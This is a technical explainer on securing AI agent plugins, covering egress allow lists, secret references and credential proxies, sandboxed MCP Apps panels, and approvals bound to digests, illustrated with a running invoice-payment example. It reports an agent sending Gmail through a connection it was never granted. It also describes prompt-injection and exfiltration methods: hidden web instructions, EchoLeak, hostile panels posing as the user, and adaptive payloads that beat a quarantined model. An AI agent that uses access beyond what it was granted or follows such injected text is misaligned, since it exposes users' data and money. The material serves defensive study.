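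Leaks of this kind are also hard to find afterwards, because the log contains only a successful, authorised request, so it is difficult to say how common they are. McKerchar notes that the best-known examples are still research demonstrations, but cites a Google study of public web pages that found a 32% rise in malicious hidden instructions between November 2025 and February 2026. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since patched, meant that a crafted email could expose data without any action by the user (Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*).

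### Network defaults in Claude Code and Codex

The two coding agents start from opposite positions.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands by default | The sandbox is off, so permission rules decide which commands run, and those commands have the user's network access | No network access |
| After the user changes the main setting | With the sandbox on, the list of allowed domains starts empty and each new domain normally needs a decision | With network access on, commands can reach any server unless the user also turns on the proxy, whose list starts empty |
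| Built-in web tools | WebFetch follows separate permission rules | Web search uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages |
| Local MCP servers | Outside the sandbox, with the user's full access | Outside the limits on commands, under separate controls |

Codex has the safer default, but a user who needs one website can open the whole internet by changing one setting. OpenAI instead runs Codex internally with a policy that permits expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

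In Claude Code, an administrator can have the proxy refuse unlisted domains instead of asking the user. By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if the sandbox can't start, so the administrator should change that too. On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen policy, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*.

For plugins, the last row of the table matters most. A company could set a strict list for shell commands in either product, and it still wouldn't apply to a server that a plugin started. Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program, which would put hooks, monitors and local servers behind the same network limit.

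### Are allow lists worth the trouble?

The Cowork case supports the broader objection that any service useful enough to allow can probably store or forward data, so an allow list may only determine which service an attacker uses. McKerchar points out that a tight list doesn't work for an agent that has to browse or try new services, and that every new integration adds an entry to maintain.

Anthropic's repair suggests tying each destination to a credential, so that the proxy would permit `api.ledger.example` only for requests that use the company's own account there. McKerchar proposes a version that doesn't require anyone to write the rules, in which the proxy records where each secret is first sent and blocks it from going anywhere else. This assumes that the first use is legitimate, which would not be true of a plugin that is hostile from its first run. Neither version stops an agent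 from putting private data somewhere public within the company's own account.

Another option is to limit the content of outgoing traffic. Scanners can look for personal data and for access keys, which often have recognisable formats. They catch careless leaks, but they can miss a supplier's price list, which has no distinctive format, or data that a hostile program encodes before sending. Scanning also requires the proxy to decrypt traffic, which can take a lot of resources and cause failures that are hard to diagnose.

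Fixed request formats are more promising. McKerchar describes a "sealed tool", in which a separate program builds the request from a few typed values, so the agent can't choose the address or add headers. A sealed `pay_invoice` tool would accept an invoice number, an amount and a payee from the company's supplier list, with no free text. McKerchar found no single project that fully implements this design, so a company would have to assemble it.

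The most dependable defence is to keep private data away from plugins with outside access, because this doesn't rely on anyone recognising a leak. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, process untrusted content and communicate externally. The related Agents Rule of Two would let an agent do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change anything outside itself.

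The invoice plugin needs to read the supplier's text, use private records and contact the accounting service, but the company could split this work between two sessions. The first would read the invoice and return only the invoice number, amount and bank details. The second would compare these with the purchase orders and contact the accounting service. The first session would then have no private records to leak. Anthropic warns that systems may place too much trust in what one agent passes to another, so the second session should still treat the bank details as untrusted.

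An allow list seems clearly worth having for a plugin that connects to only one service. The plugin can then send data only to that service, and the company can work out credential and content rules for it. For an agent that has to browse freely, a list long enough to be useful wouldn't protect much, so keeping private data out of the session is the better protection.

### The invoice worker contacts an unlisted server

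While processing invoice 1187, the worker tries to send the company's purchase orders to `files.collect.example`. It has no direct route to the network, so it requests an encrypted connection to that name through the host's proxy. It must wait for the proxy's reply before sending anything else.

The proxy's list for this plugin has one entry, `api.ledger.example`. The proxy finds no match and returns an error. It hasn't looked up the name or contacted the other server, and the purchase orders are still in the worker's memory. (With unencrypted HTTP, the worker would have sent the whole request to the proxy at once. The proxy would then have to discard the purchase orders, but they would not have gone any further.)

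The worker can still reach the accounting service, so it keeps fetching invoices. If the publisher has a good reason to use the second server, an administrator can consider adding it.

If the worker sends the purchase orders to a stranger's account at `api.ledger.example` instead, the proxy opens the connection because the name is on the list. To stop this request, the proxy has to decrypt it and check whether it uses the company's account. If the worker writes the purchase orders into a note on the company's own account, the request passes that check too, and anyone with access to the account can read them.

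## Can a plugin use a secret without receiving it?

A proxy that checks whose account a request uses has to read the credential in that request. The proxy could also add the credential to the request, so the invoice worker would never need to hold the company's access key. Hosts can already do this for ordinary web requests, but Paperclip and OpenClaw still give plugins the key.

### Four places to keep a key

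| Where the key is | Who can read it | What a compromised plugin gains |
|---|---|---|
| In the package | Anyone who can download the plugin | Nothing new, because the attacker could already read the key |
| In an environment variable | The plugin's process, the programs it starts, and often other programs under the same account | A copy of the key, and of any others in the same environment |
| In the host's store, with a reference that the worker resolves | The host, and the worker once it has asked | A copy of each key it may ask for |
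| In the host's store, with the host adding it to approved requests | The host and the service that receives the request | Use of the key through the host, for as long as the host allows it |

If a publisher leaves a key in a package, they have to revoke the key. Deleting it from the next version doesn't help much, because old copies still contain it.

Storing a key in an environment variable keeps it out of the plugin's package. But a program normally passes its whole environment to every program it starts, so a plugin that needs one key may also receive others. Agent Plugins lets each host decide whether a plugin's local server inherits the user's variables. GitLab's April advisory, *GHSA-w8hx-hqjv-vjcq* (2026), describes a Paperclip flaw that let any agent run commands on the server, which exposed all the server's variables, including API keys and database credentials.

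If a configuration contains a secret reference instead of the secret, someone who obtains a backup of the configuration learns only an identifier. But once the worker resolves the reference, it has the secret as ordinary text that it can copy, print or send.

Some systems hide the secret from the model but not from the program. In AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents*, the agent writes a placeholder in a command, and a wrapper replaces it with the secret just before the command runs. The secret reaches the model only if the command prints it, which is a common mistake.

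### How often skills leak credentials

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a public marketplace. They searched the text and code for signs of credentials, then looked for risky uses, such as passing a key to a logging function. That left 3,156 skills, which they ran with Claude Code in isolated containers stocked with fake keys, each marked to identify the skill. They ran each skill three times on its advertised task and three times with hostile text in the material it processed. Three of the researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously.

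In the sample, 520 skills (3.1%) had confirmed leaks, which suggests about 5,200 across the marketplace. The developer had been careless in 437 of them, and the other 83 were malicious.

Debug messages caused 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in the careless skills. A developer who prints a key while testing an ordinary program usually shows it only to themselves. An agent's host captures the printed text and gives it to the model, which can then repeat it if a hostile document contains instructions to do so. One Google Workspace skill printed the user's access tokens this way. A secret reference wouldn't have prevented that, because a program can print a secret after resolving the reference.

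Chen and colleagues report that 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal execution. That seems too high, because they also classify 237 of the 520 as behaving normally until they processed hostile text. By that classification, the other 283 skills leaked in at least two of their three ordinary runs.

Another 249 problems, across 107 skills, were keys embedded in the package. About 72% of these cases showed signs of AI-assisted development, but this doesn't show that AI coding tools make the mistake more likely, because there is no matching figure for skills without embedded keys. Developers fixed 91.6% of the embedded-key cases after the researchers reported them, but the keys remained in more than 50 independent copies of the repositories.

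The study tested skills from one marketplace as it stood on 12 February 2026, so the rate for MCP servers and background workers may differ. It could also have missed skills whose code contained none of the search terms.

### Paperclip resolves the reference for the agent

In the settings of a Paperclip agent, a secret reference looks like this (with the identifier shortened):

```
"LEDGER_KEY": {
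  "type": "secret_ref",
  "secretId": "8f884973-...",
  "version": "latest"
}
```

According to Paperclip's *Secrets*, the server decrypts the key at run time and puts the plain text in the environment of the agent's process. The reference therefore protects the key in the saved settings, but the running agent has it in an ordinary environment variable. The word `latest` lets the company replace the key without editing every agent that uses it. An optional strict mode rejects plain-text values for variables with names like `LEDGER_API_KEY`, but it doesn't convert values already saved.

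Plugins differ slightly because a worker asks the host to resolve its secret references and can wait until it needs a key. Since July, agents have also been able to request an approved secret when a task calls for it. Paperclip's *Agents can request secrets only when they need them* (2026) explains that an environment variable stays available for the whole run and leaves no record of when the agent reads it. Paperclip logs each request, so after an incident the company can see which runs requested the key, though not what the agent did with it.

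### OpenClaw resolves references at startup

OpenClaw's *Secrets* lists four sources for a secret reference: an environment variable, a file, an outside program such as a password manager, and OpenClaw's own store. OpenClaw resolves the references when it starts or reloads its settings and keeps the values in memory, so a password manager that later goes down doesn't interrupt work in progress.

If the source is unavailable at startup, OpenClaw usually starts anyway and disables only the part that needs the credential. Requests to that part fail, and OpenClaw's *Secrets operations and behavior* rules out trying a different credential. That is sensible because a fallback could send a request from the wrong account. OpenClaw won't start if it can't resolve the credentials that protect access to OpenClaw itself.

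According to OpenClaw's *Manifest config and secret fields*, when a reload fails, a plugin's capabilities stop working, but its routes may keep the last good value if their settings haven't changed. Keeping the old value avoids an outage, but someone may have replaced the key since then.

OpenClaw also *redacts* credentials, hiding them wherever people or programs might see them by accident. Its settings screen conceals them, its warnings omit the values and reference identifiers, and its log filter removes exact copies of resolved values. A program can easily evade the log filter by encoding a key before printing it, because the encoded text no longer matches.

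OpenClaw's references are read-only, so they don't cover OAuth tokens and other credentials that change during use (OpenClaw's *SecretRef Credential Surface*). OpenClaw's *Secrets runtime model* also warns that references "are not a process-isolation boundary". An agent with file tools can still open an old settings file that contains the key, so OpenClaw provides an audit command to find such files.

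### Letting the host add the key

For commands that an agent runs, OpenClaw has an optional proxy that supplies credentials without showing them to the command. It is off by default. OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* describes the process:

1. An administrator ties a stored key to one or more exact host names, such as `api.ledger.example`.
2. When the agent starts a command, OpenClaw puts an encrypted stand-in in the environment variable where the command expects the key.
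3. The command sends a request containing the stand-in.
4. The proxy checks that the stand-in belongs to this process and that the key may go to this host. It then swaps in the real key and forwards the request.
5. When the command exits, the proxy withdraws its access.

Many existing programs can use this without modification, as long as they follow the proxy settings and trust the proxy's certificate. If a program bypasses the proxy, it can send only the stand-in, which the service will reject.

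The proxy's main drawback is that it serves only commands that run directly on OpenClaw's host machine. Commands in OpenClaw's sandbox don't get the stand-ins, so a user has to choose between sandboxing a command and letting it use these secrets. Outside the sandbox, a command may be able to read other credentials from files.

A permitted service can also return the key, according to OpenClaw's documentation. The proxy replaces stand-ins in the body of a request as well as in its headers. A hostile command could therefore send the accounting service a note containing its stand-in, which the proxy would replace with the real key, and then read the note back. A host could prevent this attack by adding the key only to the header used for signing in, but a service that repeats its callers' headers in its responses would still reveal the key.

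A plugin framework can avoid stand-ins by making the request itself. In uni_plugin's *secrets.rs*, the plugin receives a handle, which it can pass to a host function that uses the secret to fetch a web page. The plugin has no function for turning the handle into the secret. This is tidier than rewriting traffic, but authors have to write their plugins to use handles, and the host has to support every sign-in method those plugins need.

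### Agent Plugins and the Context7 example

Agent Plugins bans secrets in readable package files, including in the environment variables that `mcp.json` can set for a local server and the fixed headers for a remote one.

The specification also rules out the usual workaround. Some hosts let an author write a placeholder such as `${LEDGER_KEY}`, which the host replaces with the user's own key. A host that follows Agent Plugins must not replace placeholders in web addresses or headers. In a local server's settings, it may replace only two placeholders, both for folder locations.

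Version 1.0 has no portable secret reference either. A shared one would probably have the same problem as shared network permissions, because with the same line in its package, a plugin would receive a readable key in Paperclip but only a placeholder on a host that adds credentials itself.

Context7, a service that gives coding agents current documentation for programming libraries, had to work within these rules. Some of its older plugins send an API key that the host fills in from an environment variable. In the new format, according to Gules, in *Agent Plugins Explained*, the server would receive the literal text of the placeholder. Context7 therefore chose OAuth, a protocol that lets a user authorise an application to act for them at a service without giving it their password. The sign-in has four steps:

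1. The host contacts Context7's server, which replies that the user must sign in.
2. The host finds the server that handles authorisation and registers itself there.
3. The host opens a browser, where the user approves the access.
4. The host stores the resulting token and uses it for later requests.

The package contains only a web address, and the user never pastes a key anywhere. People whose hosts can't run this sign-in need one of Context7's older plugins, which the company still maintains.

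OAuth works well here because the host makes the connection. A local server that needs its own access to a service is harder to support because, under the standard, it can't rely on inheriting a key and has no portable way to request one. Its author could build a separate sign-in, but then the plugin would hold the token and could leak it, as the Google Workspace skill did.

### Conditions for using a reference

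A reference is only a name, so knowing it shouldn't be enough to use the secret, and the host has to decide who may. GitLab's *GHSA-3xx2-mqjm-hg9x* (2026) describes a flaw in Paperclip that let a user with access to one company list, create or revoke the keys of another company's agents by putting an agent's identifier in a web address. Paperclip had checked the type of user but not which company they belonged to.

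For a plugin that can pay money, the host should tie each reference to five things:

- The plugin and its version. Atlassian limits its secret service for plugins to each plugin's own secrets. Recording the package's digest as well would prevent someone who takes over the plugin from inheriting the key with their first release.
- The tenant, meaning the company or person whose key it is. Paperclip's *Secret scopes and the responsible user* describes secrets for which each user stores their own value. A run uses the value of the person responsible for it, and doesn't start if that person hasn't supplied one.
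- The destination. OpenClaw's exact host names do this, and its proxy checks again if a service redirects the request.
- The operation. SHADI, an agent runtime described in AGNTCY's *Architecture*, separates permission to read a secret from permission to sign or authenticate with it. An invoice plugin also needs a distinction between fetching invoices and paying them.
- An expiry. OpenClaw withdraws a command's access when the command exits, but a background command keeps its original access even if an administrator changes the settings. A worker that runs for months needs a time limit too.

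### Misuse without the key

A compromised invoice worker could request a payment to the wrong supplier, and the host would add the correct credential. In April, a Paperclip user reported a similar problem with email. According to GitLab's *GHSA-gqqj-85qm-8qhf* (2026), an agent sent a real message from a Gmail account that the user had connected to ChatGPT but never to Paperclip. The agent could use the existing connection without having a copy of the Gmail credential.

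Hiding the key from the plugin still limits the damage. An attacker who copies the key can use it from any machine, for anything it permits, until the company cancels it. Without a copy, the attacker has to go through the host every time, so the company can stop the attack by disabling the plugin. This is a large improvement for a key that only reads invoices. It helps much less with payments, since one payment may be all the attacker wants.

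AGNTCY distinguishes the risk that the wrong program receives a secret from the risk that the right program follows hostile instructions and misuses it. For valuable credentials, it recommends that a trusted component perform the action and return only the result.

Limiting what the invoice plugin's worker can do with a key matters more than hiding the key from it, so the company should ask the accounting service for two keys. The host would use a read-only key for the worker's hourly requests and a payment key only for payments the bookkeeper has approved. If the service issues only one key, with full access, the host has to inspect each request and decide whether it would move money.

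### The invoice plugin asks for another plugin's secret

Suppose the company also has a payroll plugin, which uses a reference called `payroll-key`. A hostile library inside the invoice worker sends the host a request to resolve that name.

The host looks only at the references that this company has granted to this version of the invoice plugin. It finds one, `ledger-key`, and returns an error:

```
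secret_unavailable: no secret is available under this reference
```

The worker would get the same error for a name that doesn't exist. If the host returned "permission denied" for real secrets and "not found" for invented ones, the library could try thousands of names and identify which services the company uses. Response times could also reveal this, so the host doesn't search the company's full store in either case.

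An honest developer who mistypes `ledger-key` gets the same unhelpful message. The host can put the real reason in a log that only administrators can read.

When a command tries to send a secret to the wrong host, OpenClaw's proxy returns a more detailed error, which names the secret and gives the exact command that would permit the new destination. This reveals little, because the process already had the stand-in for that secret. But an agent with command-line access might try that command, so only an administrator should be able to change these settings.

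The invoice worker can still use `ledger-key`, and invoice 1187 is unaffected. An administrator who notices the request should disable the plugin anyway and find out what caused the request, since paying suppliers doesn't require access to payroll.

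## Can a plugin's interface be isolated from the host application?

A browser can stop a plugin's panel from reading the host's session or changing the host's pages, but not from displaying something false. Even if the host never gives the invoice worker a stored key, the plugin's panel can show the bookkeeper a box labelled "Enter your password".

Hosts differ in how much they isolate plugin interfaces. MCP Apps, the MCP extension for interactive interfaces, requires isolation. Paperclip runs plugin screens as trusted code in its own page. OpenClaw supports both approaches and enables the trusted one by default.

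### From the sidebar button to the panel

A Paperclip plugin's manifest lists its launchers and slots. According to Paperclip's reference for plugin authors, a launcher's declaration specifies where its button or menu entry goes, what a click does, and where and at what size the view opens. A *slot* is a space in the host's screens that a plugin can fill, such as a dashboard widget, a project tab or a settings page.

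For the invoice plugin, the host adds "Invoices" to the sidebar. When the bookkeeper clicks it, the host loads the panel, which sends a message requesting the list of unpaid invoices. The host passes the request to the worker, whose own permissions still apply, and returns the answer to the panel. The panel can send more messages when the bookkeeper clicks inside it.

A hostile panel in this position could read the data that keeps the bookkeeper signed in to the host, imitate one of the host's dialogs, or trigger actions as though the bookkeeper had asked for them.

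### How a browser isolates a panel

Browsers separate pages by *origin*, the combination of protocol, host name and port. Code from one origin can't read another origin's pages or stored data. A host can therefore isolate the plugin's panel by serving it from a different origin and displaying it in a frame, a web page inside another page.

The frame's `sandbox` setting removes further abilities, and the host restores those the panel needs. `allow-scripts` lets the panel's code run. If the host leaves out `allow-same-origin`, the browser gives the frame an *opaque* origin, which matches no other. Granting both permissions to a panel served from the host's own origin is a mistake, because the panel's code can then remove the sandbox.

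A *content security policy* lists the addresses a page may load files from or contact. If the list is empty, the panel can't open its own connection to any server.

The panel and the host communicate through messages. The browser attaches the sender's window and origin to each message, and the sender can't forge them. The browser reports every opaque origin as `null`, so the host can't identify a plugin by origin alone. The host should first check that the message came from the window it opened for this plugin, then that the message names a known operation with arguments of the right type.

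floegence's *ReDevPlugin* (2026), a plugin platform for other products to build in, gives each panel a private message channel instead. The surrounding page keeps all the access tokens, and the panel's frame has scripts but no origin of its own.

| What a hostile panel tries | In the host's own page | In a sandboxed frame on another origin |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the host's stored data | Works | The browser blocks it |
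| Using the host with the bookkeeper's login | Works | The panel has to send a message, and the host decides |
| Changing an amount elsewhere on the screen | Works | The browser blocks it |
| Imitating a host dialog | Works anywhere on the page | Works inside the frame |

### Running in the host's own page

Paperclip's instructions for plugin authors describe a plugin's interface as "trusted same-origin host code", which the manifest's capabilities don't restrict. The documentation for DealDesk, which has a similar plugin system, explains that a plugin's interface can therefore call the application's ordinary web functions with the user's session. The browser attaches the login to each request, so the plugin doesn't have to steal it.

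An early Paperclip design report recommended against copying OpenCode, whose plugins run inside the application and can change its behaviour directly. Paperclip's workers run separately, but its plugin screens can still change the application around them.

Paperclip normally generates a plugin's settings form itself and masks saved secrets. A plugin can replace that form with its own page, according to Paperclip's guide for operators, and the plugin's code can then read a key as the user types it. The permissions card, which shows the operator what the plugin may do, normally appears beside the form, so the same code could also rewrite the card.

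OpenClaw gives trusted plugin interfaces even more access. According to OpenClaw's *Feature plugins*, a plugin's browser code can call any function that the signed-in person may use, including administrative functions if that person is an administrator. The plugin can also offer replacements for the message box, the conversation and the display of tool results. One function inserts text into the message box and sends it as if the user had pressed Enter.

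These interfaces are available by default for every enabled plugin. An administrator can turn them off for user-installed plugins, which removes those plugins' views. But code that has already run stays in each open browser tab until someone reloads the tab.

### MCP Apps

Maintainers of MCP at OpenAI and Anthropic wrote MCP Apps with the creators of an earlier project, MCP-UI, and Model Context Protocol (2025) announced the proposal in November 2025. It is one of two official extensions in the July 2026 release of MCP, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Extensions have their own versions, and the Model Context Protocol's *@modelcontextprotocol/ext-apps* page lists 26 January 2026 as the stable one. Salomon, Yosef and colleagues (2025), in *SEP-1865*, set out how it works:

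1. The MCP server declares an HTML page at an address beginning with `ui://`, and a tool's metadata points to it. The host can fetch the page before anyone calls the tool, inspect it and record its digest.
2. The page's metadata lists the outside addresses it needs and any browser permissions it wants, such as the camera. The host may allow less than the page requests but must not allow undeclared addresses. If the list is missing, the page gets no outside connections.
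3. The host displays the page in a sandboxed frame. If the host is itself a web page, it must use two frames, one inside the other, with the outer one on a different origin from the host.
4. The panel and the host exchange opening messages, and the host then sends the panel the tool's arguments and result.
5. The panel can request further tool calls through the host, but only to its own server. The host must refuse if the tool's `visibility` setting doesn't include the panel.

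The second, outer frame lets an app's scripts run outside ChatGPT's origin. In a talk at AI Engineer Europe 2026, Barthelet explained that ChatGPT's own content security policy would block these scripts. Relaxing that policy would let them run in ChatGPT's origin, where an app could read ChatGPT's local storage and send it to the app's developer.

The specification restricts what the panel's code can reach much more tightly than what its messages can do. By default, a tool's `visibility` includes both the model and the panel. If the invoice plugin's author left the setting out of `pay_invoice`, the panel could request payments. The host may prompt the user for approval first, but the specification doesn't require it.

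A panel can also send a message to the conversation with the role "user". The host should add it with that role, and again need not ask for the user's consent. Another kind of message adds text to the model's context for later turns, and the host need not show it to the user. A hostile panel could use either kind to tell the agent that the bookkeeper wants invoice 1187 paid to a new account. A careful host would label this text as coming from the plugin and show it to the user before the model receives it.

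The panel can also still send data out through the host. It can put whatever the bookkeeper types into a tool call, which the host will normally forward to the plugin's server, or ask the host to open a link with data in the address. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* states that the default policy prevents data from going to undeclared servers, but this is true only of the panel's own connections.

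The person and the model may get different figures. A tool result can include structured data that goes to the panel but not into the model's context. This saves context space, but a malicious server could give the agent one amount and show the bookkeeper another.

Hosts can be stricter than the specification. OpenClaw's *MCP Apps* describes a host that gives each panel an opaque origin, so panels can't read one another's data. A panel's tool calls must also satisfy the rules for the agent run that created it. After a restart, OpenClaw can display an old panel again, but the panel can't call tools until a new run authorises it. OpenClaw leaves MCP Apps off by default, and its security audit warns administrators who turn them on. New users therefore start with the trusted interfaces but not the isolated ones, which seems backwards.

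### Imitated dialogs

Salomon and colleagues list phishing as a threat and acknowledge that a sandboxed panel can display misleading content. They advise hosts to mark clearly where the panel begins and ends. But their specification also lets a panel request no visible border, and some hosts let panels fill the window. The host decides in both cases, and it should keep the border and refuse full screen for a plugin that handles money.

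A border helps only if people notice it. It is safer for the host to show important dialogs where a panel can't draw, such as partly over the host's own toolbar, and never to ask for a password inside a panel's area. Replacing passwords with passkeys would help more, because the browser uses a passkey only with the site that registered it, so a copied login screen on another site can't collect anything useful. Passkeys don't stop a panel from showing a false invoice total, though, and no browser setting can detect one.

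### Why origin checks fail inside one page

A host might try to keep plugins in its own page and label each request with its origin. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang et al., 2026) tested a similar idea on WebMCP, a draft web standard that lets a page offer tools to an AI agent. In the paper's scenario, a shopping site's own code shares a page with an advertising script that an attacker controls. Both have the site's origin, so under the draft standard either can add tools and replace or remove the other's.

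WebMCP-Phalanx adds two layers of protection. In the first, the browser gives a script an unforgeable token when the script registers a tool, and only a script with that token can change or remove the tool. The browser also labels each tool by its origin and behaviour. In the second, a quarantined model with no access to tools reads suspicious descriptions and results before the agent acts on them.

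The tokens worked well. Attempts to replace or remove another script's tool succeeded in 20 of 20 trials without them and in none with them. The labels did little against malicious instructions in a tool's description or results, as the number of successful attacks shows:

| Protection | Instructions in the description | Instructions in the result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Labels only | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
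| Labels, with suspect text removed by fixed rules | 25 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Labels and the quarantined model | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

The labels failed because the advertising script has the site's origin. When it registers a tool, it gets a valid token like any other script, so the origin check passes. Lee and colleagues conclude that page code can't fix this. The browser would have to identify individual scripts, and the site would have to declare which ones it trusts.

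None of the fixed attacks got past the quarantined model, but an attacker who knew the model's instructions and could see which attempts worked got past it with 15 of 16 payloads. The attacker did this by moving the persuasion into the tool's name, usually after one rewrite. The researchers simulated the browser's part in JavaScript, and they didn't test the confirmation screen they propose for the riskiest actions.

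In another of their tests, a tool on one page returned instructions to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to another page. Removing the tool lowered the attack success rate only from 80% to 70%, because the instructions were still in the agent's conversation. Cancelling the trust labels on that old text as well lowered the rate to zero. Similarly, a host that closes a hostile panel should also deal with any text the panel has already given to the model.

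WebMCP tools aren't plugin panels, so these percentages don't apply to Paperclip or OpenClaw, but the problem with origins does. If the invoice panel and the payroll panel both run in the host's page, their requests have the same origin as the host's own code.

### The case for trusted panels

Panels in the host's page are easier to write and look better. Nous Research's Hermes Agent gives desktop plugins the application's own components, colours and icons, so they match it "pixel-for-pixel". A plugin can be one plain JavaScript file with no build step. Paseo similarly supplies shared libraries when a plugin runs, according to its *Plugin reference*.

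These panels can also do things that a frame can't, such as replacing the message box or adding a button to an existing menu. They may open faster because the host doesn't have to load two frames and wait for the opening messages.

The speed advantage is probably small, since a host can fetch an MCP Apps page in advance and people often wait seconds for the model. MCP Apps passes the host's colours, fonts and border styles to the panel, but not spacing or ready-made components, so the panel looks similar to the host but not identical. For a payment plugin, a small visible difference is useful because a perfect match makes it harder to tell which part of the screen the plugin controls.

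Isolation makes plugin interfaces harder to write, particularly in the strictest designs. ReDevPlugin rejects inline scripts, embedded frames and SVG icons, and requires the panel's code to be a single self-contained file. A frame with an opaque origin also can't use ordinary browser storage, so the host has to save the panel's settings for it.

Isolating the interface also helps less when the rest of the plugin is unconfined. If Paperclip's worker can already read the server's files, putting its panel in a frame doesn't remove that access. A company may not need the frame for a plugin it wrote itself, but the frame seems worth the extra work for a plugin from an outside publisher, because without it the plugin can act as whoever opens the page.

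### The invoice panel asks to pay

Suppose the invoice plugin's panel runs in a sandboxed frame and has a "Pay now" button beside invoice 1187. The bookkeeper clicks it, and the panel sends the host this message:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 31,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_invoice",
    "arguments": {
      "invoice": "1187",
      "amount_eur": 4200,
      "payee": "paper-supplier"
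    }
  }
}
```

The host confirms that the message came from the invoice plugin's window, that the format is correct, and that the panel may request this tool. It then checks its own records for an approval of this payment, finds none, and returns an error. It doesn't contact the accounting service, so the 4,200 euros stay in the company's account.

A message from a panel is a request and carries no authority, so the host has to get the bookkeeper's decision through its own approval dialog, outside the frame. This may annoy a bookkeeper who has just clicked "Pay now", but the host can't see the button's label, and the panel's code could have sent the same message without any click. Adding `"approved": true` to the message wouldn't help, because the panel's code would have written that too.

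If the panel ran in the host's own page, it could skip the message. Its code could press the Approve button in the host's dialog, or use the bookkeeper's login to send the same request the button sends. The host would record that the bookkeeper approved the payment, and would make it.

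## Does an approval cover the action that is carried out?

Even when the bookkeeper presses Approve in the host's own dialog, the payment sent can differ from the one on the screen. The plugin might change the amount afterwards or use the same approval twice. A host can prevent both by recording exactly what the bookkeeper approved and checking the payment against that record before sending it. Researchers tested approval mechanisms in October 2026 and found that half of those they could measure allowed the action to be changed after approval.

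A check like this can't help if the bookkeeper approves without reading, and several 2026 studies suggest that people often do.

### Actions that need a person's decision

A host should ask a person before an action that is irreversible, costly, visible to outsiders, or able to change what the plugin may do later. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, calls an action irreversible if the host can't restore the earlier state by itself. Making a payment, sending an email, and deleting a file from someone else's server are all irreversible in this sense. An edit is reversible if the host holds it in memory until somebody confirms it.

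Permission changes are easy to underestimate because people can often undo them. A change to the paper supplier's bank details in the accounting service takes only a moment to reverse, but every later payment goes to the new account until somebody notices. The host should therefore treat that change like a payment.

Installing the plugin doesn't approve any of these actions. The administrator decided only that the plugin may ask for payments. Invoice 1187 may not have existed then, in which case nobody could have judged its amount or payee.

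The person who installs a plugin may also lack the authority to spend money. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a junior underwriter whose software lets them approve insurance for an $8.2 million property, although company rules reserve that decision for a senior colleague. The host has to check the approver's authority as well as the plugin's permissions.

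### One approval, from request to payment

European payment rules already tie an approval to its contents. When someone authorises a remote payment, the code they enter must be linked to the amount and the payee, both of which they must see, and changing either one makes the code invalid. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply the same idea to everything an agent does. For the invoice plugin, the process would go like this:

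1. The host turns the plugin's request into a complete record of the action and rejects any field it doesn't recognise. If the request names only "paper-supplier", the host looks up the account number, so that the record contains the account the money will reach.
2. The host computes a digest over the type of action, its arguments and target, the plugin's version, an expiry time and a unique approval number.
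3. The host shows the action to the bookkeeper in a place where the plugin can't draw, using only the record. If it includes the agent's explanation at all, it labels that text as untrusted.
4. The host stores the bookkeeper's decision with the digest. For a large payment, it can also have a passkey on the bookkeeper's phone sign the digest.
5. Just before the payment, the host recomputes the digest from the request it is about to carry out. It refuses if the digests differ, the approval has expired or it can't complete the comparison.
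6. The host marks the approval as used and sends the payment. If two copies of the request arrive together, only one can use the approval.

The record might look like this (the values are invented, and the account number and digests are shortened):

```
action      pay_invoice
invoice     1187
amount      420000 euro cents
pay to      account ...4471
plugin      invoice plugin 1.4.0, package 9f2c...
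approval    58, valid until 15:00
digest      71c4...
```

The amount is in whole cents because programs can write the same decimal number in different ways, and each way gives a different digest. Kodathala and colleagues found this problem in an otherwise strong approval design from Microsoft. Three of five sample numbers would have produced a different digest in a program written in another language. The mismatch is more a nuisance than a danger, because it would block a legitimate action.

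If the connection fails just after step 6, the host may have no record of whether the accounting service made the payment. It should check with the service before trying again, because a second attempt could pay the supplier twice.

### The amount changes after approval

Suppose the bookkeeper approves the payment at 14:40. At 14:45 the worker asks the host to carry it out under approval 58, but with a different amount:

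```
              Approved          Requested
invoice       1187              1187
amount        420000            620000          different
pay to        ...4471           ...4471
digest        71c4...           e09b...         different
```

The host refuses and doesn't contact the accounting service, so no money moves. It also cancels approval 58, because something went wrong between the dialog and the payment. If the supplier has sent a corrected invoice that adds 2,000 euros for delivery, the host can show the bookkeeper both amounts and ask for a new decision.

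If the account number had been fraudulent from the start, the digests would still match, because the bookkeeper would have approved that account. The host can make the fraud easier to notice by marking accounts that the company has never paid before, as the gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues does.

An approval can also become outdated while the action stays the same. Bhadane and colleagues describe a $4,800 insurance claim that an agent may approve because it is below $5,000. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200, which requires senior approval. A digest of the $4,800 payment would still match the one that was approved. Their system therefore records the facts behind each approval and withdraws the approval if any of them change. In a scripted test of 42 cases, it identified 15 outdated approvals and stopped 14 of the actions in time. The comparison system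 never rechecked approvals, so the test illustrates the idea but doesn't show that it works better than an ordinary check just before payment.

A short expiry limits this problem without requiring the host to track every relevant fact. For a payment, a few minutes is usually enough.

### What ten agent runtimes do

Kodathala and colleagues listed seven properties of a sound approval and examined ten agent runtimes (the software that runs an agent's loop) for six of those properties. They tested nine: Agno, AutoGen AgentChat, CrewAI, Google ADK, LangGraph, the MCP Python SDK, the OpenAI Agents SDK, Pydantic AI and smolagents. They assessed the tenth, OpenClaw, only by reading its released code. CrewAI and AutoGen each have two approval mechanisms and smolagents has none, so the ten runtimes have 11 mechanisms in total.

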